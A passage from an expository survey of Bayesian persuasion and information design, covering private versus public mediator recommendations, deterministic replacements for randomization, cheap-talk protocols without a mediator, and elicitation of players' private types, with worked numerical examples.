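Public messages are enough only if the players are alike. Suppose the firms don't affect each other's payoffs. In a good market, investing earns the first firm 0.4 and the second 0.8, and in a bad market each firm that invests loses 1. The agency can get the first firm to invest in a bad market 40 percent of the time and the second 80 percent of the time. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, show that a mediator with a supermodular goal should make the "yes" recommendations overlap as much as possible. Here the second firm should hear "invest" whenever the first does, and sometimes when it doesn't. But the second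 firm must not learn what the first was told, because if it knew that the first had been told to stay out, it would know that the market was bad. On average, 1.6 firms invest under the private rule and 1.4 under the best public one.

The advantage of private over public recommendations can grow with the number of players. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) studies rules that players still follow after some recommendations leak, a condition public rules always meet because they contain no secrets. It proves that with a supermodular goal and $n$ players, the best private rule outperforms the best public one by at most a factor proportional to $n$.

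There are also exceptions in the submodular case. In Chen and Qi (2025), *Optimality of Public Persuasion for Single-Good Allocation*, a school adviser recommends a student to several employers, but the student can take only one job. Suppose the student's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A job with the first employer is worth 2 to the adviser, and one with the second is worth 1. The first employer makes an offer if it expects the quality to be at least 0.9, and the second if it expects at least 0.7.

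If the adviser dealt with each employer as though the other didn't exist, the adviser would recommend the student to the first when the quality is above 0.8 and to the second when it is above 0.4. But the second employer would know that students above 0.8 will go to the first, leaving it only those between 0.4 and 0.8, who average 0.6. It would therefore make no offers, and the adviser would get 0.4 on average.

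The adviser can do better by publicly naming one employer for each student. The adviser names the first employer if the quality is between 0.8375 and 0.9625, the second if it is any other value above 0.5, and nobody otherwise. The average quality is then exactly 0.9 for the first employer and 0.7 for the second, and the adviser gets 0.625. No private rule can beat this. The adviser's goal is submodular, since the second offer adds nothing once the student has the first, but secrecy is unnecessary because neither employer gains from making an offer when the adviser has named the other. Chen and Qi show that this result depends on there being only one student. With two identical students and two employers, the employers no longer compete, and public recommendations are not always best.

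### Why a mediator who wants to help may still hide the truth

An adviser who shares a single agent's goal can tell the agent everything. With several players, telling everyone everything may be a mistake, because each player can use the information in ways that hurt the others.

Bergemann and Morris show this by adding a spillover to the investment game. Each firm gets an extra $z$ whenever the other firm invests. Since $z$ doesn't depend on a firm's own choice, the obedient rules stay the same, but each firm now wants the other to invest even in a bad market.

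Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $z = 2$, and the agency wants only to maximize the firms' total payoff.

| What the agency does | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Says nothing, and neither firm invests | 0 |
| Reveals the state | 1.25 |
| Always recommends investing in a good market, and does so 56% of the time in a bad one | 1.56 |

When both firms invest in a bad market, each loses 0.9 on its own investment but gains 2 from the other's. If both knew the state, neither would invest in a bad market, so both prefer the rule that sometimes misleads them. Each would do even better if it alone knew the state and the other kept following the advice. A contract to invest in every market would give them 1.8 each, but the agency can't enforce one. Keeping the firms uncertain about the state achieves only part of the same gain.

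The agency should hide the state when $z$ is above 0.9, since a joint investment in a bad market then raises the total payoff. Below 0.9, it should reveal the state. If each firm gains less from investing when the other also invests, with $\varepsilon = -0.1$ and $z = 2$, the agency should hide the state and send each firm a private recommendation. Each firm then gets 1.30, compared with 1.27 under the best public rule and 1.15 if it learns the state.

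A mediator can also help by discouraging investment. Suppose there is no spillover, but the firms crowd each other, with $\varepsilon = -0.3$. If both know that the market is good, both invest and get 0.1 each, while one firm investing alone would get 0.4. The agency can instead pick one firm at random in a good market and tell only that firm to invest. A firm told to stay out thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the market is good, in which case the other firm has been told to invest. Investing would lose it 0.63 on average, so it obeys. Each firm's expected payoff doubles, from 0.05 to 0.1. The agency could get the same total by always picking the same firm, so the random choice only makes the rule fair here.

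Something similar happens when competing firms decide how much to produce without knowing the level of demand. They want to know demand accurately, but also to avoid all expanding at once. According to *Static Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016), a mediator who wants to maximize the firms' joint profits should tell them everything if extra output lowers the price only slightly, and nothing if it lowers the price steeply. In between, each firm should get its own imperfect signal, with errors independent of the others'. In a bank run, by contrast, each depositor is more willing to stay if the others stay. For games of this kind, Bergemann and Morris find that public signals are best for a mediator who acts in the players' joint interest.

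Road traffic is a practical case, because drivers who choose their own fastest route ignore the delays they cause others. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, note that giving drivers more information can make traffic worse, and that public messages such as road signs are inefficient. They study a planner who knows the state of the roads and privately recommends routes through drivers' phones to minimize total travel time. In their model, the share of drivers sent along each route depends only on the state of the roads, and drivers are assigned to routes at random. For some networks, they work out exactly when this advice can produce the traffic the planner would choose if it could give orders.

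*The Power of Signaling* (Nachbar and Xu, 2020) compares telling players everything, the best public rule and the best private rule, for a mediator who cares about the sum of the players' payoffs or costs, none of which can be negative. Switching from one to another improves that sum by at most a factor equal to the game's price of anarchy, which is the ratio between the total in the worst equilibrium and the best possible total. For example, if selfish driving never makes total travel time more than a third longer than necessary, then fully informed drivers never spend more than a third longer on the road in total than drivers who get the best private advice.

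## What can replace the mediator's coin flip?

A randomized rule works by keeping the players unsure about something. A deterministic rule can also create this uncertainty, as long as its recommendations depend on facts that the players can't see.

### A card that lies face down

In matching pennies, the only obedient rule recommends each of the four pairs of sides with probability 1/4. Suppose a playing card lies face down on the table, each suit is equally likely, and only the mediator has looked at it. The suit doesn't affect the payoffs, but we can still treat it as a state. The mediator uses this rule:

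| Suit | Player 1 hears | Player 2 hears |
|---|---|---|
| Spades | Heads | Heads |
| Hearts | Heads | Tails |
| Diamonds | Tails | Heads |
| Clubs | Tails | Tails |

The rule is deterministic, and the players may know all of it. A player who hears "heads" can rule out two suits. The opponent shows heads in one of the remaining suits and tails in the other. Obeying and switching therefore both have an expected payoff of 0, as they do when the mediator tosses coins.

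The rule fails if a player learns even a little about the card. If player 1 sees that the card is red and then hears "heads", the card must be a heart. Player 2 will then show tails, so player 1 wins by showing tails too.

Whether a rule counts as randomized depends partly on what we include in the state. Zeng builds on an idea of Gentzkow and Kamenica, who rewrite any randomized rule as a deterministic function of the state and the result of a random device. In practice, replacing the coin flip depends on whether the mediator already has access to some fact that the players can neither see nor predict. The mediator can reveal this fact afterward so that everyone can check that the recommendations followed the rule, which a private coin toss doesn't allow.

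### How many states need a coin?

The four suits happen to fit matching pennies exactly. If the hidden fact had five equally likely values, the mediator couldn't give each pair a probability of 1/4 by assigning whole values to pairs. It would need to randomize, for example by assigning one value to each pair and choosing among the four pairs at random when the fifth value came up.

In general, the number of states that need a coin has a limit that doesn't depend on the total number of states. Suppose the players have no types. The mediator's best rule solves a linear program, and at least one solution is a corner of the polytope of obedient rules. At a corner, there are at most as many positive probabilities as constraints that hold with equality. If there were more, we could shift the positive probabilities slightly in some direction or its opposite without breaking any constraint. The rule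 would then lie halfway between two other obedient rules, so it wouldn't be a corner.

In each state the probabilities must add up to 1, which gives one equality per state. Let $m$ be the number of obedience constraints that also hold with equality. With $S$ states, a corner has at most $S + m$ positive probabilities. Each state uses at least one of them, because the mediator has to recommend something, and a state with a random recommendation uses at least one more. If $k_\theta$ is the number of action profiles that the rule might recommend in state $\theta$, then

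$$\text{number of states with a random recommendation} \;\le\; \sum_\theta (k_\theta - 1) \;\le\; m \;\le\; \sum_i |A_i|\,(|A_i|-1).$$

The last sum is the total number of obedience constraints, since player $i$ could respond to each of $|A_i|$ recommendations with any of $|A_i|-1$ other actions. For two players with two actions each, it is 4. If there are 1,000 equally likely states, the mediator then needs a coin in at most 4 of them, or 0.4 percent of the time.

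The earlier examples all respect the limit, and some reach it:

| Best rule for | States | Obedience constraints that hold with equality | States with a random recommendation | Extra profiles, $\sum_\theta (k_\theta - 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two firms that help each other | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two firms that crowd each other | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chicken, with a total payoff of 9.6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

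With only one state, this is the count that Rudov and colleagues use. *Constrained Information Design* (2018) similarly shows that an adviser with a single agent needs to create at most as many different beliefs as the number of states plus the number of binding constraints on the adviser.

Dividing the single firm's market more finely can remove the need for a coin. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of market, five good and five bad, and the firm can't tell them apart. Investing in the five good ones gains $5 \times 0.55 = 2.75$, which covers the losses from 2.75 bad ones. The agency recommends investing in all the good markets, in two of the bad ones, and in a third bad one with probability 0.75. Without a coin, it would have to drop the third bad one, and the chance of investment would fall from 0.775 to 0.7. If there were 20 good kinds and 20 bad ones, the gains would cover exactly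 11 bad ones, and the agency could reach 31/40, or 0.775, without a coin.

Without a coin flip, a mediator sometimes can't match the best randomized rule, and how much that matters depends on the game. If the hidden fact in matching pennies has 1,001 equally likely values, no deterministic rule is obedient, because 1,001 isn't divisible by 4. In chicken with the same 1,001 values, the mediator can recommend (L, L) for 200 of them, (L, R) for 400 and (R, L) for 401. This rule is obedient and gives a total payoff of 9.599, compared with 9.6 for the best randomized rule.

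The limit is looser when players have types, because each type of each player has its own obedience constraints. At most $\sum_i |T_i|\,|A_i|\,(|A_i|-1)$ combinations of state and types then need a coin flip, where $|T_i|$ is the number of types of player $i$. If both players know the state, each has as many types as there are states. With two actions each, the limit is then four times the number of states, but there are only as many combinations as states, so the limit has no effect.

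### A state with a continuum of values

Now suppose that the state is a quantity such as the exact level of demand, and that no single value of it has positive probability. Such a state is called atomless. The counting argument suggests that a mediator should never need a coin here, since a few leftover values would have a total probability of zero. Zeng proves a result of this kind under three conditions:

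- The state is atomless and independent of the players' types.
- The players have finitely many actions and the mediator has finitely many messages.
- All payoffs, including the mediator's, are pseudo-separable. This means that each is a sum of finitely many products, in which one factor doesn't depend on the types and the other doesn't depend on the state:

$$u_i(t,\theta,a) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} f_{i,n}(\theta,a)\,g_{i,n}(t,a).$$

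Then for every randomized mechanism there is a deterministic one with the same equilibria, and in each equilibrium the mediator and every type of every player get the same expected payoffs. This theorem applies to any randomized rule, not only to corners as the counting argument does, and it covers mechanisms that first ask the players to report their types.

A deterministic rule can imitate a coin. Suppose the quality of a market is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and an adviser tosses a fair coin to choose between "invest" and "wait", so the advice reveals nothing about quality. The adviser could instead recommend investing whenever the quality is between 1/4 and 3/4, and waiting otherwise. The firm would still hear "invest" half the time, and the average quality would be 1/2 after either recommendation. If the firm's payoff is linear in quality, only this average matters to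 it, so it would react as it does to the coin. Recommending investment whenever the quality is above 1/2 would also produce "invest" half the time, but the firm would learn which half of the range the quality is in.

If the payoff also depends on the square of the quality, the firm can learn something from the middle-half rule, because quality is more spread out after "wait". But the adviser can cut the range into eight equal pieces and recommend investing when quality falls in the first, fourth, sixth or seventh. The average quality and the average of its square are then the same after either recommendation.

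The Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, published in the early 1950s, shows that this kind of division exists for any finite list of quantities. Let $h_j(\theta)$ be the probability that the mediator sends message $j$ in state $\theta$, for $m$ possible messages. Let $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_n$ be atomless measures, which are ways of assigning a total to each set of states. One of them might be the probability of the set, and another might be the payoff from some action, added up over the set and weighted by probability. Then there are functions $h_j^*$ that take only the values 0 and 1, add up to 1 in every state, and satisfy

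$$\int h_j \, d\nu_k = \int h_j^* \, d\nu_k \quad \text{for every message } j \text{ and every } k = 1, \dots, n.$$

The functions $h_j^*$ describe a deterministic rule that matches the original rule on all $n$ measures.

The proof uses Lyapunov's convexity theorem. Suppose the mediator sends a message with probability 1/2 in every state. Each set of states has a list of $n$ totals, one from each measure. By Lyapunov's theorem, these lists form a convex set if the measures are atomless. The empty set gives a list of zeros and the set of all states gives the full totals, so some set must give exactly half of each total. The mediator can send the message in exactly the states in that set.

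When the players have finitely many types, Zeng applies the theorem separately to each combination of reported types. The new rule has to preserve the probability of each combination of messages and what it contributes to each player's expected payoff, for all possible types and actions. A player's gain from any lie or disobedience depends only on these numbers, so everyone's incentives stay the same.

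With infinitely many types, the list of numbers to preserve becomes infinite, and the Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem no longer applies. Pseudo-separability makes the list finite again, because the factors that depend on types can come outside the integrals. Zeng then needs a further argument, based on work by Jean-François Mertens, to combine the separate rules for all possible reports into one well-defined mechanism.

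### When the state can't replace the coin

Zeng gives a counterexample for each condition. In the one with the prosecutor and the judge, the state isn't atomless because the defendant is either guilty or innocent, so the prosecutor has no further detail to use in deciding which innocent defendants to accuse.

The case with infinitely many messages is more technical. In one example, a mediator shifts the state up or down by 1/3 and reports the result, tossing a coin to choose the direction only when the state is in the middle of its range. No deterministic rule is equivalent to this one.

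The counterexample for pseudo-separability has one player, who must guess whether the state is above or below a threshold, which is the player's type. The state and the threshold are both uniform between 0 and 1. The mediator's signal indicates which half of the range the state is in and is right 80 percent of the time. Roughly, a deterministic rule would have to match the original rule's probability of each message above every possible threshold. This is possible only if the messages have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at almost every state, as in the original rule, and a deterministic rule cannot do this because it sends only one message at each state.

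The most important counterexample for games is the version of chicken in which both players know the state that multiplies their payoffs. The state is atomless, but because the players see it, it isn't independent of their types and can't replace the coin that the mediator needs in every state. A card hidden from the players could replace the coin.

### How simple can the deterministic rule be?

A rule that depends on the exact value of the state could be very complicated. Candogan and Strack (2023), in *Optimal disclosure of information to privately informed agents*, show that it can be fairly simple if all payoffs are linear in the state. They assume that there are finitely many types and that the state is independent of them and has a continuous distribution on an interval. If there is only one player, or if there are several with finitely many actions, some optimal mechanism divides the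 interval into sets for each combination of types and recommends one action profile throughout each set.

These sets are also laminar, which means that the smallest intervals around any two of them are either nested or don't overlap. The middle-half rule is laminar, because the interval around "invest" runs from 1/4 to 3/4 and lies inside the interval around "wait", which runs from 0 to 1. The rule with eight pieces isn't laminar, because its intervals run from 0 to 7/8 and from 1/8 to 1. Linear payoffs depend only on probabilities and averages, so the mediator doesn't need such an intricate pattern.

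The mediator can describe a laminar rule with finitely many actions by listing the endpoints of the intervals, so the search for the best rule has finitely many unknowns. Candogan and Strack also count incentive constraints to bound how many recommendations can be interleaved in one stretch of the state's range. The bound is $|T| + 2$ for a single player with $|T|$ types, however many actions there are, and $\sum_i |A_i|^2\,|T_i| + 2$ for several players.

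In their example, two firms can each produce 0, 1 or 2 units. The price equals the demand level, which is between 4 and 12, minus the firms' total output. Each firm privately knows whether its cost is 4 or 6 per unit, and the mediator knows the demand level. The rule that maximizes the firms' total profit often has one firm produce two units and the other none, while the rule that is best for consumers more often has each firm produce one. Neither rule needs a coin flip, because the recommendations depend only on the costs and the exact demand level.

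### Using the players' private information

The players' own information can also replace a coin. Suppose each player in matching pennies sees a private number, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and independent of the opponent's. Each can show heads if the number is above 1/2 and tails otherwise. Chen, He and colleagues (2015), in *A Foundation of Deterministic Mechanisms*, call this self purification. It works only if the private information is varied enough. In a version with ten actions, each player should choose each action 10 percent of the time. A player who sees the same signal 20 percent of the time can't do this without a coin, because they would choose the action assigned to that signal too often.

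Chen and colleagues show that a mechanism can also use one player's private information in place of a coin flip for another, which they call mutual purification. Suppose two bidders have values between 0 and 1, and the mechanism gives an object to the bidder whose value is in the upper half, tossing a coin if both values are in the same half. Instead of tossing a coin, it can divide each half into two quarters and give the object to bidder 1 if both values are in the same quarter, and to bidder 2 if they are in different quarters of the same half. Bidders who know only their own value still think they have an even chance of winning a tie, so their incentive to report truthfully doesn't change. This wouldn't work with a single bidder, who would know the only value the mechanism could use.

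### Letting the players toss the coins

A mediator who can neither toss coins nor send private messages can still carry out private recommendations if the players supply the randomness. *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk* (Lehrer and Sorin, 1997) shows this with a version of chicken. Both players get 7 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 3 and the other gets 8. The goal is for both players to yield half the time and for each to yield alone a quarter of the time, which gives each player 6.25 on average. Tossing a public coin to decide who yields alone would give each player 5.5 on average.

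Each player secretly chooses a number from 1 to 4 at random and sends it to a machine, which announces a color according to this table:

| | Player 2 chose 1 | Player 2 chose 2 | Player 2 chose 3 | Player 2 chose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chose 1 | Red | Red | Red | Blue |
| Player 1 chose 2 | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| Player 1 chose 3 | Red | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Player 1 chose 4 | Blue | Red | Blue | Blue |

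A player who chose 1 or 2 yields on red and pushes ahead on blue, and a player who chose 3 or 4 does the opposite. For example, if player 1 chose 1, the outcomes in the four columns are, in order, both yield, both yield, only player 2 pushes ahead, and only player 1 pushes ahead. The other rows have the same mixture in a different order, so player 1 can't improve the odds by choosing a particular number. The same is true for player 2.

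The color is public, but it means different things to players with different numbers. If player 1 chose 1 and sees red, they know that player 2 chose 1, 2 or 3 and so will yield with probability 2/3. They would have learned the same thing from a private recommendation to yield.

Lehrer and Sorin prove that, in games with two or more players, a machine of this kind can produce any correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers. They also extend the result to players with types. They point out that elections have the same form, since each voter knows their own vote and the public result.

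### Talking without a mediator

The players may not need a machine either if they can talk to each other before they act. Economists call this cheap talk because the messages don't affect payoffs directly.

Two players who know the payoffs can replace a public coin by speaking at the same time. In chicken, each can say "heads" or "tails", and they can agree that player 1 pushes ahead if the words match and player 2 does if they don't. Neither can bias the result as long as the other chooses at random. But both players hear the whole conversation, so it can do no more than a public coin, and in chicken their total payoff still can't exceed 9. Urbano and Vila found a way around this limit, as Gerardi (2002) reports in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*. They showed that two players can do everything a mediator can if the players can solve only problems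 of limited computational difficulty, because they can then hide information in coded messages.

With more players, some can hold information that the others lack. Gerardi describes a simple scheme for three players. Suppose they want to choose one of three action profiles, A, B and C, with equal probability. Player 3 should go left in A and B and right in C, and should learn nothing else about which profile was chosen.

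1. Player 2 secretly picks a number from 1 to 3, say 1.
2. Player 1 secretly matches the numbers to profiles at random, say 1 to B, 2 to C and 3 to A. Player 1 also gives the profiles random code names, say red for A, green for B and blue for C.
3. Player 1 sends player 2 the list with the code names: 1 is green, 2 is blue and 3 is red.
4. Player 2 looks up their number and sends "green" to player 3.
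5. Player 1 tells player 3 that red and green mean left and blue means right.

Player 3 goes left without knowing whether the profile is A or B. Player 1 doesn't know which number player 2 picked, and player 2 doesn't know what "green" means. But player 2 could send "blue" instead, and player 3 could not tell.

Bárány's *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992) shows that four or more players can carry out any correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities by talking to each other, without a mediator. Two players send each message to a third, who compares the two versions. If they differ, the receiver stops the conversation, the players check the record to find the cheater, and the others then play whatever is worst for that person. Forges's *Universal Mechanisms* (1990) extends the idea to players with private information, again with at least four players,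 using a single scheme that works for every game.

These threats may not be credible, because punishing a cheater might hurt the players who do it, and a receiver who notices cheating might prefer to keep quiet. Sequential equilibrium is a stricter standard, which requires that players also want to follow their plans after something has gone wrong. With at least five players, Gerardi meets this standard by having three players send each message, so that the receiver can trust the majority and no player gains by cheating alone.

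Later work reduced the number of players needed to four when there is one cheater. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) proves that talk can replace a mediator when there are more than $3k$ players, even if up to $k$ of them collude. With two colluders, seven players are needed. If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, there must be more than $4k$ players.

*Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024) also needs only four players, who hold eleven versions of the conversation at once. In one version, everybody takes part normally. In six others, one for each pair of players, the two members of the pair never talk to each other directly. In the last four, one for each player, that player says nothing that matters. If the checks reveal cheating in the first seven, the players work out who cheated and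 use the version in which that player said nothing that matters. The cheater therefore gains nothing, and nobody has to carry out a threat that would lower their own payoff.

| Who replaces the mediator | Players needed | What the result requires of the players' plans |
|---|---|---|
| Bárány | 4 or more, known payoffs | Nash equilibrium |
| Forges | 4 or more, private information | Nash equilibrium |
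| Gerardi | 5 or more | Sequential equilibrium |
| *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* | More than $3k$ with $k$ colluders | Sequential equilibrium |
| Laclau and colleagues | 4 | Best responses even after cheating |

Three players aren't always enough to replace a mediator with conversation. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) proves that, with three players, conversation can't replace some mediators if it must work without knowledge of the players' payoffs. The economist Elchanan Ben-Porath claimed that three players were enough whenever they had a suitable punishment available, but the proof contained a serious error, and the corrected version needs four players.

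Even when there are many players, they can use talk only to replace the mediator's coin flip and pool what they already know. Two firms that have done no research can't learn whether the market is good by talking to each other, so they can't reproduce the agency's advice. Dai and Merotto (2026) note in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* that an uninformed mediator could produce any outcome of a conversation by asking the players for their types.

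Public talk can achieve even less. Dai and Merotto study firms that compete on price and privately know the demand for their own products. A mediator can sometimes get them to share this information by telling a firm more about its rivals' prices if it reports low demand, which makes up for the lower prices the rivals then charge. If the firms instead make simultaneous public announcements, each hears the same things from its rivals whatever it says. Dai and Merotto show that such announcements never convey any information when the firms' usual prices are above their common cost.

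## What changes when players have private information?

Bayes correlated equilibrium assumes that the mediator can tie its recommendations to the players' types. That is realistic if the mediator can read the same reports as the players, but not if a firm does its own research and keeps the results to itself. Bergemann and Morris compare three cases:

- An omniscient mediator observes the types.
- A mediator with elicitation asks the players for their types and then recommends actions.
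- A mediator without elicitation can't ask, so it sends each player a list with one recommendation for every type the player might have.

### A firm with its own signal

Suppose a single firm gains 0.9 by investing if the market is good and loses 1 if it is bad, and the two cases are equally likely. As before, $p_G$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that the firm invests when the market is good and when it is bad. If the firm knows only the prior, the agency can bring about any pair with $p_B \le 0.9\,p_G$.

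The firm now has a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. It breaks even when the market is good with probability $1/1.9$, or about 0.53, so without a recommendation it would invest only after a good signal. In a good market, $p_{Gg}$ is the probability that an omniscient agency recommends investing to a firm with a good signal, and $p_{Gb}$ is the probability that it does so to a firm with a bad signal. The corresponding probabilities in a bad market are $p_{Bg}$ and $p_{Bb}$.

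Each type has its own obedience conditions. For a firm with a bad signal, the hard recommendation to follow is "invest", and for a firm with a good signal it is "stay out":

$$0.3 \times 0.9\,p_{Gb} \ge 0.7\,p_{Bb}, \qquad 0.7 \times 0.9\,(1 - p_{Gg}) \le 0.3\,(1 - p_{Bg}).$$

The second condition puts a floor under investment. An agency that wants as little investment as possible can always recommend staying out in a bad market, so that $p_{Bg} = 0$. Even then, $1 - p_{Gg}$ can't exceed $0.3/0.63$, or about 0.48, because otherwise a firm with a good signal would ignore the advice. So this firm must invest in at least 52 percent of good markets. Since 70 percent of firms in a good market have a good signal, $p_G$ is at least $0.7 \times 0.52 \approx 0.37$. If the signal is right with probability $q$ and a good market pays $x$, the bound is

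$$p_G \ge q - \frac{1-q}{x}.$$

The firm could earn $(0.63 - 0.3)/2 = 0.165$ on average by following its own signal. In this example, an omniscient agency can achieve exactly those pairs $(p_B, p_G)$ that give the firm at least this much. These pairs form a triangle with 40 percent of the area of the original.

Better signals shrink the triangle further. With 90 percent accuracy, $p_G$ is at least 0.79, and a firm that knows the state invests when the market is good, whatever the agency recommends. But a signal that is right less than about 53 percent of the time does not change the triangle, because the firm would stay out after either result.

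### Asking the firm

An agency that wants as much investment as possible, and can see the signal, should always recommend investing to a firm with a good signal. To a firm with a bad signal, it should recommend investing in every good market and in 39 percent of bad ones. This rule would fail if the agency had to ask for the signal, because a firm with a good signal would lie. It earns 0.33 by telling the truth, but would earn $0.63 - 0.3 \times 0.39 \approx 0.51$ by claiming a bad signal and getting the more informative advice meant for the other type.

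Truth-telling therefore adds a condition for each type. A firm with a good signal is honest if

$$0.63\,p_{Gg} - 0.3\,p_{Bg} \ge 0.63\,p_{Gb} - 0.3\,p_{Bb},$$

and a firm with a bad signal is honest if

$$0.27\,p_{Gb} - 0.7\,p_{Bb} \ge 0.27\,p_{Gg} - 0.7\,p_{Bg}.$$

We can combine the two into

$$0.39\,(p_{Gg} - p_{Gb}) \le p_{Bg} - p_{Bb} \le 2.1\,(p_{Gg} - p_{Gb}).$$

In each market, a good signal must therefore lead to at least as many recommendations to invest as a bad one, and the gap between the types in one market limits the gap in the other. These limits prevent the agency from achieving very high or very low investment.

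| What the agency knows | Lowest possible $p_G$ | Highest chance of investment | Firm's payoff when investment is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm has no signal | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| It sees the firm's signal | 0.37 | 0.785 | 0.165 |
| It has to ask | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.257 |

In the last row, the agency gets the most investment by ignoring the firm's answer. It recommends investing in every good market and in 39 percent of bad ones, the highest share at which a firm with a bad signal will still follow the advice. A firm with a good signal would have followed less accurate advice, so it gains because the agency can't tell which type it is.

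The lowest $p_G$ rises because a firm with a bad signal can also gain by lying about it. If the agency recommended investing only to firms with a good signal, and only in good markets, a firm with a bad signal could claim a good one and learn when to invest. To prevent this, the agency has to make its advice less reliable by also recommending investment in a quarter of bad markets.

### Lying and then disobeying

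So far we have assumed that a firm that lies then follows the advice it gets. But a firm could also lie and then disobey, which economists call a double deviation. This may be profitable even under a rule that makes lying alone and disobeying alone unprofitable.

Suppose the firm can also make a small investment, which gains 0.6 in a good market and loses 0.5 in a bad one. The agency asks the firm for its signal and tells it to stay out if the signal is bad. If the signal is good, the agency recommends the large investment in every good market and in 45 percent of bad ones. A firm with a bad signal thinks the market is good with probability 0.3.

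| What the firm does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Reports honestly and stays out | 0 |
| Reports honestly and makes the small investment anyway | −0.17 |
| Claims a good signal and follows the advice | −0.045 |
| Claims a good signal and makes the small investment on hearing "invest" | 0.0225 |

A firm with a bad signal that saw the advice given to a firm with a good signal would not risk the large investment, but it would make the small one. The agency can prevent this by recommending the large investment in at least 51.4 percent of bad markets instead of 45 percent.

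Bergemann and Morris prove that double deviations add no constraints when there is one firm, two states and two actions. "Invest" is always better news about the market than "stay out", whichever type the agency intends it for. A firm that lies about its type therefore does best either to follow the advice or to take the same action whatever the advice, which it could also do without lying.

The general condition has to rule out every combination of a lie and a reaction. Let player $i$ with type $t_i$ report $t_i'$ and then play $\delta_i(a_i)$ whenever the mediator recommends $a_i$. A rule is incentive compatible if, for every player $i$, every true type $t_i$, every report $t_i'$ and every function $\delta_i$ from recommendations to actions,

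$$\sum_{a,\,t_{-i},\,\theta} u_i\big((a_i,a_{-i}),\theta\big)\,\sigma(a \mid t,\theta)\,\pi(t \mid \theta)\,\psi(\theta) \;\ge\; \sum_{a,\,t_{-i},\,\theta} u_i\big((\delta_i(a_i),a_{-i}),\theta\big)\,\sigma\big(a \mid (t_i',t_{-i}),\theta\big)\,\pi(t \mid \theta)\,\psi(\theta).$$

The false report changes the recommendations, so it appears inside $\sigma$ on the right-hand side. It does not change the player's beliefs about the world, so $\pi$ still contains the true type. Setting $t_i' = t_i$ gives the obedience constraint, and setting $\delta_i(a_i) = a_i$ gives the truth-telling constraint.

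With several players, double deviations can matter even if there are only two actions. Suppose two firms each privately get a red or black card. The cards have the same color if the market is good and different colors if it is bad. Each card is equally likely to be red or black in either market, so a firm learns nothing about the market from its own card, but a mediator who learns both colors knows whether the market is good. The mediator asks the firms for their colors and recommends that both invest if the colors match.

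Suppose a firm that invests alone gains 0.55 in a good market and loses 1 in a bad one, and each firm loses an extra 0.1 if both invest. An honest, obedient firm earns 0.45 in good markets and 0 in bad ones, or 0.225 on average. A firm that lies about its color and follows the advice invests only in bad markets. But a firm that lies and then does the opposite of what it is told invests alone in every good market, because its lie leads the mediator to advise its rival against investing. It earns 0.275 on average, more than an honest firm. If each firm instead gained an extra 0.1 when both invested, an honest, obedient firm would earn 0.325 on average, while lying and doing the opposite would still earn 0.275, so the mediator could rely on the reports.

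### Platforms that collect firms' data

The same temptation arises for commercial platforms that pool data from competing firms and sell them pricing advice. *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel, 2026) gives the example of RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The paper studies games in which each firm's best action is a linear function of the other firms' actions, a common state that the platform observes, and the firm's own private type.

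Suppose firms set prices, and each firm's type is the strength of demand for its product. If the platform raises the rivals' recommended prices when a firm reports strong demand, every firm wants to exaggerate its demand, because higher rival prices bring it more customers. The natural deviation is a double one, in which a firm misreports its demand and then sets the price that suits its true demand. A fee that rises with the reported type can stop this. Firms with strong demand sell more and so benefit more from high rival prices, which makes them willing to pay a fee that the others would refuse.

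Bonatti and colleagues show that without such fees, the platform can provide information only about the state, and one firm's report can't affect what the others do. With fees, the platform can achieve the highest joint profits that obedience allows, so inducing firms to report truthfully doesn't reduce their joint profits. When firms compete on price, consumers do best if the platform discloses nothing. When the firms' types vary enough, the profit-maximizing mechanism needs no randomness, because its recommendations are exact linear functions of the state and the reports. A firm still can't separate the state from the other firms' reports using its recommendation.

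### When the mediator can't ask

A mediator that does not ask players for their signals sends each player a list saying what to do for each possible signal. With one firm and two actions, the agency needs only three lists: "invest whatever your signal", "invest only if your signal is good" and "stay out". It can reach the lowest $p_G$ of 0.45 by sending "invest only if your signal is good" in 64 percent of good markets and 25 percent of bad ones, and "stay out" otherwise.

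Bergemann and Morris prove that with one player, two states and two actions, a mediator who gives the player a list of recommendations, one for each type, can achieve everything that a mediator who asks for the player's type can. Truth-telling requires the more optimistic type to hear "invest" at least as often as the less optimistic type in each state of the market. The mediator can therefore make up the difference with the list that tells only the more optimistic type to invest.

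In richer settings, a list can reveal too much, because the player also sees the recommendations meant for other types. Suppose the market is good half the time and there are two equally likely kinds of bad market. The firm's only private information is the result of a coin toss unrelated to the market. The agency asks for the result, then recommends investing in good markets and in one kind of bad market, the first kind if the coin landed heads and the second if it landed tails. A firm told to invest believes the market is good with probability 2/3 and expects to gain 0.27, so it obeys, and it has no reason to lie about the coin. But if the agency had to send lists, the firm would see "invest either way" only in good markets, so it would know whether the market was good and never invest in a bad one.

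A mediator that can't ask players for their private information also can't pass that information from one player to another. Suppose two firms that don't affect each other have signals that are right 80 percent and 60 percent of the time. If the mediator can ask for the signals, it can recommend that both firms follow the better one, but otherwise it can't make the second firm's action depend on the first firm's signal.

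### More private information means fewer obedient outcomes

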